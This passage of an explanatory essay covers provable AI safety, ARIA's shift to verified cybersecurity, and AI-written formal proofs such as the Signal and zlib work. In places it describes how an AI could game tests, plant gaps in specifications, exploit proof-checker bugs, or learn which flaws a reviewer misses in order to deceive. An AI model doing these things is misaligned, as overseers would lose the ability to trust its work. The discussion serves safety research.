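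Ammann suggested using cryptography to show that a proof belongs to a particular system and that nobody has altered it since. A digital signature can do this for a file, but it can't show that a chip's wiring matches its design. Ammann agreed that people would also have to trust the hardware.

Omohundro's answer was to state what the attacker can do and prove that the device withstands it. If attackers can only send digital messages, a proof about the software may be enough. If they can reach the hardware, the proof needs a model of the hardware's physics. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, he gave the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads parts of memory in a pattern that changes neighbouring bits. A proof that assumes memory is reliable does not cover this attack, so Omohundro wanted a model that includes the memory chip's electromagnetic behaviour.

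One project he and Goldhaber proposed was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", and bet $10,000 against $1,000 that it would fail. A co-author of the 2024 paper accepted. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has both verified such a design and made at least three of the locks. If somebody has, experts get until the end of 2027 to pick one.

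At those stakes, the co-author would profit on average only if the chance of winning were above one in eleven, or about 9%. The co-author later estimated that chance at below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

Readers also asked what would count as picking the lock, and one asked whether that included using an electronic key that measures the lock and adjusts its own shape. Although a lock has one simple function, the bet needed an agreed definition of failure, a model of metal parts and a way to manufacture the lock that the proof describes.

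### Slower and narrower systems

Omohundro wrote that an AI that cannot prove its actions safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". A reader replied that this rule would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if applied to every potentially dangerous use. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds made a similar objection to building verified tools in place of general AI. Fox and Sotala had argued in 2013 that a team waiting for a perfect theory would lose to one that did not wait, and a company that waits for proofs has the same problem.

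Ammann replied that the cost would fall because developers could reuse the world model and specification for each new AI. Goldhaber and Omohundro expected public demand to change after a disaster, such as an AI attack that shut down a power grid, and wanted detailed plans to be ready by then. Another reader thought that replacing so much infrastructure would take five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with AI to help. Omohundro answered that AI would do most of the work.

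For software, the evidence so far favors the optimists. Willison (2025) reported a prediction by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, because AI-written code needs stronger checks and AI makes the tools easier to use. The 2026 proofs about software libraries and Signal also support the optimists, but they provide little evidence about the cost of a world model, which needs data as well as proofs. A better test would be to run a verified controller and an ordinary one on similar power grids and compare their cost and performance.

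### When the cryptography fails

Several of these replies depend on cryptography. Ammann would use it to connect a proof to a machine, and Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper-sensing chips protect secret keys. Sherman and colleagues found that most of SecureDNA's security goals depend on TLS, the standard way to encrypt web traffic.

The security of a digital signature is usually conditional. Cryptographers may prove that anyone who can forge the signature can also solve a certain mathematical problem, and then assume that the problem is too hard to solve in practice. They assume this because many people have tried and failed. A reader of *Provably Safe AI* who had worked on such proofs was sceptical of the whole approach for this sort of reason, and added that cryptographers had needed decades to define concepts much simpler than safety.

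Suppose a machine runs only programs that carry a verifier's signature, and the verifier signs only programs with a proof of safety. Anyone who can forge the signature can make the machine run an unsafe program. A monitor that checks for departures from the model may not catch this, because a good forgery is identical to a real signature.

AI has made this more than a theoretical worry. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies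 said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so the public cannot tell whether any system in this dispute is affected. But any guarantee that depended on the affected cryptography being sound was based on a false assumption from the start. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. The designers of a verified system would have to be able to make the same kind of change and then prove that the system is still safe.

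Some guarantees avoid this weakness because their proofs do not assume that any mathematical problem is hard. Examples are the proofs that the seL4 kernel matches its specification and that min(max(x,0),10) lies between 0 and 10. Designers need such assumptions mainly when a machine has to recognise a program, a person or another machine from a message that anyone could have sent.

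## From verifying the AI to verifying its output, 2025 and 2026

ARIA had set aside £18 million of its £59 million programme to train AI for the tasks that Dalrymple's gatekeeper needed. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the competition for this money. By May 2026 it had also dropped the next stage of its work on physical systems such as power grids and decided to start with software security. AI was by then writing proofs far faster than people could.

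### ARIA's change of plan

The £18 million would have gone to a single non-profit. ARIA had already paid for a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing proposals. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year was more capable than he had expected. He thought ARIA would probably choose none of the teams, because general-purpose models would soon have many of the skills the winner was going to develop. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

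ARIA put the money into software tools instead. In ARIA's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who took over the programme from Dalrymple, described tools that should let large numbers of AI agents build models and proofs together. One is a common language for models that mix physics, chance, ordinary software and neural networks. Another is a database that stores a theorem only if a proof comes with it, so agents can use each other's results without trusting each other. Other tools would help people find hidden assumptions in what the agents produce.

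The work on applications had started earlier. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine British teams would develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The programme also supported a team led by the start-up HASH, which interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Faster proofs probably do little to shorten this interviewing and modelling.

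ARIA let the first projects finish but cancelled the second phase. It had wanted the projects to demonstrate a way of offering AI to the public much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. This plan relied on developers not making their riskiest models openly available, an assumption ARIA now considered false. A verified grid controller could still be useful, but it would give a company little reason to withdraw a chatbot it was already selling.

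Dalrymple had hoped in 2024 that countries would agree to use superhuman AI only with a gatekeeper's guarantee. Ammann also wrote that such an agreement had become less likely to come in time, and that the programme would concentrate on "societal resilience", which means making the systems people depend on harder to damage.

This is a large retreat from the original aim. Resilience limits the damage from powerful AI that nobody has restricted, whereas a gatekeeper would have restricted the AI itself. But resilience requires much less cooperation, since an electricity company can install verified software without waiting for AI companies or foreign governments to agree.

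In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) explained why she wanted to start with cybersecurity. Anthropic's models had reportedly found thousands of security flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system that its developers audit unusually carefully. Attackers and defenders can both use such models, but defenders also have to install every repair, often on old systems that they cannot easily switch off. A proof could rule out a whole class of flaws, including those that nobody has found yet.

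Dalrymple's favourite example was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet. DARPA's HACMS programme had shown that verified software could withstand professional hackers. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive.

ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of hackers attacks each verified system. Even if every proof is correct, the hackers may find that one relies on a false assumption. ARIA is still accepting proposals, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists the award as £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

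Ammann does not yet know how fast these methods will spread from software to engineering and decision-making, or whether they will justify another round of funding in 2027, the programme's last year. She also asks how a verified component can reach the people who need it without losing the assurance that the proof provides. For instance, a water company might connect a verified firewall to old equipment that breaks one of the proof's assumptions.

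### How proofs became cheap

In 2024 AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by writing formal proofs in the language Lean. By June 2026, Ammann could cite general-purpose models that wrote such proofs about real software without special training in theorem proving.

Formal proof suits teams of agents because the work is easy to divide. Once somebody has stated an intermediate result precisely, one agent can try to prove it while others assume it and carry on. The proof checker evaluates every attempt, so an agent can fail thousands of times without a person having to read the failures. An AI that writes ordinary code may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by handling only the cases they contain. Dalrymple pointed out that this shortcut is much harder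 with a proof checker, since a proof has to cover every case.

Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 formal specifications for software. For each one, an AI model had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. General-purpose models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. The scores are a year old, and newer models would probably do better. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, so it did not test whether a model can work out what a program should do.

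The team that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a data-compression library used on almost every computer. They proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several companies doing similar work. One of them, Harmonic, used its AI agent on a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The agent fixed some bugs and proved that a faster version of the code was equivalent to the original.

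Proving that a new program is equivalent to an old one avoids much of the work of writing a specification, because the old program serves as the specification. However, the new program will also contain any mistakes that remain in the old one.

### The Signal proof

Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal was much larger. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent, guided by people, writes the specification. A team of other agents then searches for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms that it establishes the approved specification.

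The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, although Kohli and Chaudhuri mentioned only "over three million" in the announcement. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report in *Wired* that the work took four weeks. The seL4 proof had 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. An AI may write a far longer proof than a person would, so line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, but the extra length can't account for so large a difference in speed.

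They proved, among other properties, that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and that the conversation can later become secret again. Earlier proofs about widely used protocols like Signal's had covered the mathematical design or parts of the code. Chaudhuri and colleagues were the first to connect such security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Unlike the original seL4 proof, theirs does not assume that a compiler translated the program correctly, because they worked with the compiled machine code.

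The proof applies to a program built for one-to-one messaging, not to the whole of Signal's library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists other omissions, including group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, and key generation. If a faulty generator produced guessable keys, an attacker could read the messages even though the proof was correct.

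The 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of what each machine instruction does. At 50 lines to a page, those 26,000 lines would fill about 520 pages. Other projects could reuse the description of machine instructions, but each new program needs its own specification.

### Code that meets a bad specification

The proof about zlib shows how a correct program can fail to be useful. If the only requirement is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, a program that copies the file unchanged at both steps meets it but saves no space.

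People who write specifications make mistakes of this kind without noticing. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example in which GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It made two demands:

- Every element of the result appears in both lists.
- The result contains no repeats.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies it, because an empty list contains no wrong elements and no repeats. The first requirement should have been that an element appears in the result if and only if it appears in both lists.

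Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent formalization" for turning what a person wants into specifications that a computer can check. He argues that this, rather than writing code, is now the main obstacle to reliable software. A user who asks an AI to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want 1, 2, 3, 4 or may want 1, 3, 4. The AI can write a program for either, prove that it meets its specification, and still give the user the wrong one.

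A computer can find some of these mistakes automatically by checking whether the specification accepts a wrong answer. For example, the right answer for the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 is 2, 3. When the computer changes the answer to 2 alone, GPT-4's specification still accepts it, so the specification is too weak. In the same evaluation, the method also found specifications that people had mislabelled or damaged through copy-and-paste errors.

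DeepMind's researchers tested their Signal specification in a similar way. According to the *Wired* report, they ran AlphaProof Code on old versions of Signal with known flaws, and it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not meet the specification. This is good evidence that the specification rules out mistakes programmers have already made, but weaker evidence that it rules out mistakes nobody has thought of.

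Even the corrected specification for common elements accepts both [2, 3] and [3, 2]. Some users care about the order, and no automatic method can determine whether a given user does. As Lahiri puts it, only the user can finally judge whether a specification is correct.

His group therefore built TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ, and shows the user one of these inputs with a proposed output. The user accepts or rejects the output, and TiCoder discards the candidates that don't fit. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short, self-contained problems. In a large program, the candidates may differ in thousands of places, and a busy user will answer only a few questions.

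TiCoder's method also misses any case where all the candidates agree but are wrong. For example, if every candidate is written as if bank transfers were always positive, nothing would lead TiCoder to prompt the user about negative ones.

Letting one AI write both the specification and the code is also risky. Weak specifications are easier to meet, so training that rewards verified code will also reward weak specifications unless someone else controls them. The DeepMind team reduced this risk by freezing the specification before the other agents started on the proofs.

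Yudkowsky faced the same problem in 2005, when he wanted to translate a human intention into an invariant. Lahiri is working on it for single programs, where the user can usually recognise a wrong answer on sight, and he still considers it unsolved. A safety specification for an AI that acts in the world is harder to check this way, because people may disagree about the right answer or learn it only after the damage is done.

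Some of ARIA's researchers are looking for ways to settle such disagreements. Ammann wants groups of people to be able to deliberate over acceptable risks, with mathematical bargaining methods to combine their preferences. A proof can then show that a grid controller keeps the risk of a blackout below the agreed limit, but not that the limit is fair to a hospital at the end of a power line.

### Models that prove each answer

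Developers can also train a neural network to supply a proof with every answer. Amit and three colleagues proposed this approach, known as "self-proving models", in *Models that prove their own correctness* (2025). People write a fixed program, the verifier, which sends the model queries about each answer and accepts the answer only if the model's replies prove it correct.

The greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both, makes a simple example. Suppose the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60 is 12, and adds that

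3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12.

The verifier checks that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 12 and cannot be larger than 12. The verifier therefore needs only a few steps of arithmetic to establish that the answer is right.

A model that wrongly answered 6 could not make this verifier accept that answer. It would need an equation of the same kind that comes to 6, but every such combination of 84 and 60 is a multiple of 12. This holds however clever the model is and whatever its goals, so the guarantee is much stronger than a high score on a test.

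The model may still fail to prove a correct answer. The verifier then rejects that answer, and the user receives no answer rather than a false one. Training can make such failures rare on average for the kinds of question the model was trained on, but it gives no assurance about an unusual question.

The method also works only on questions for which someone can write a verifier. A program can check a divisor, but nobody has written one that can check whether medical advice is sound. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers the case where a person does the checking. The classical theory assumes that the verifier makes every check exactly, but people make mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly accepts only 1% of ordinary bad arguments might accept far more from a model that has learned which flaws the reviewer tends to miss. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to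 how the reviewer would fare against a model trying to deceive.

Even a perfect verifier only establishes that an answer is correct. Much encryption relies on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. If a model found them, anyone could check the answer by multiplying them, and a criminal could use it to read other people's messages.

### The goals of the models

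None of these proofs concerns the goals of the AI that wrote them, which is one of their advantages. If the agents that worked on Signal had wanted something quite different from what DeepMind wanted, Lean's checker would still have accepted the same proofs.

The advantage disappears wherever people rely on AI for something the checker does not examine. For example, AI helped write Signal's specification. An AI could deliberately leave a subtle gap in it, and the agents' proofs would then be valid but of little use. It could also look for a bug in the proof checker. Ammann suggested verifying the checkers partly for this reason and partly because the world is about to depend on them for a huge number of AI-written proofs.

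She acknowledges the problem in her list of open questions. The programme assumes that AI can speed up formal verification without anyone having to trust it blindly, but she writes that how much help people can get "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". ARIA is therefore watching whether alignment methods keep working as models become more capable, and whether it should assume that the leading models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". Yudkowsky had wanted a proof that would make this assumption unnecessary. Without one, developers must rely on tests, which can miss what a more capable model would do.

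A proof about a model's goals would need a definition of those goals in terms of the model's parameters, and researchers have no such definition for a large language model. They can more easily prove properties of the software around the model. Ammann has suggested verifying the systems that companies use to train, test and run AI, and ARIA's work on containing agents has a similar purpose. A verified container could guarantee, for example, that a programming agent changes only the files in one folder. If the agent's user then runs a program from that folder on another computer, the guarantee does not cover what the program does there.
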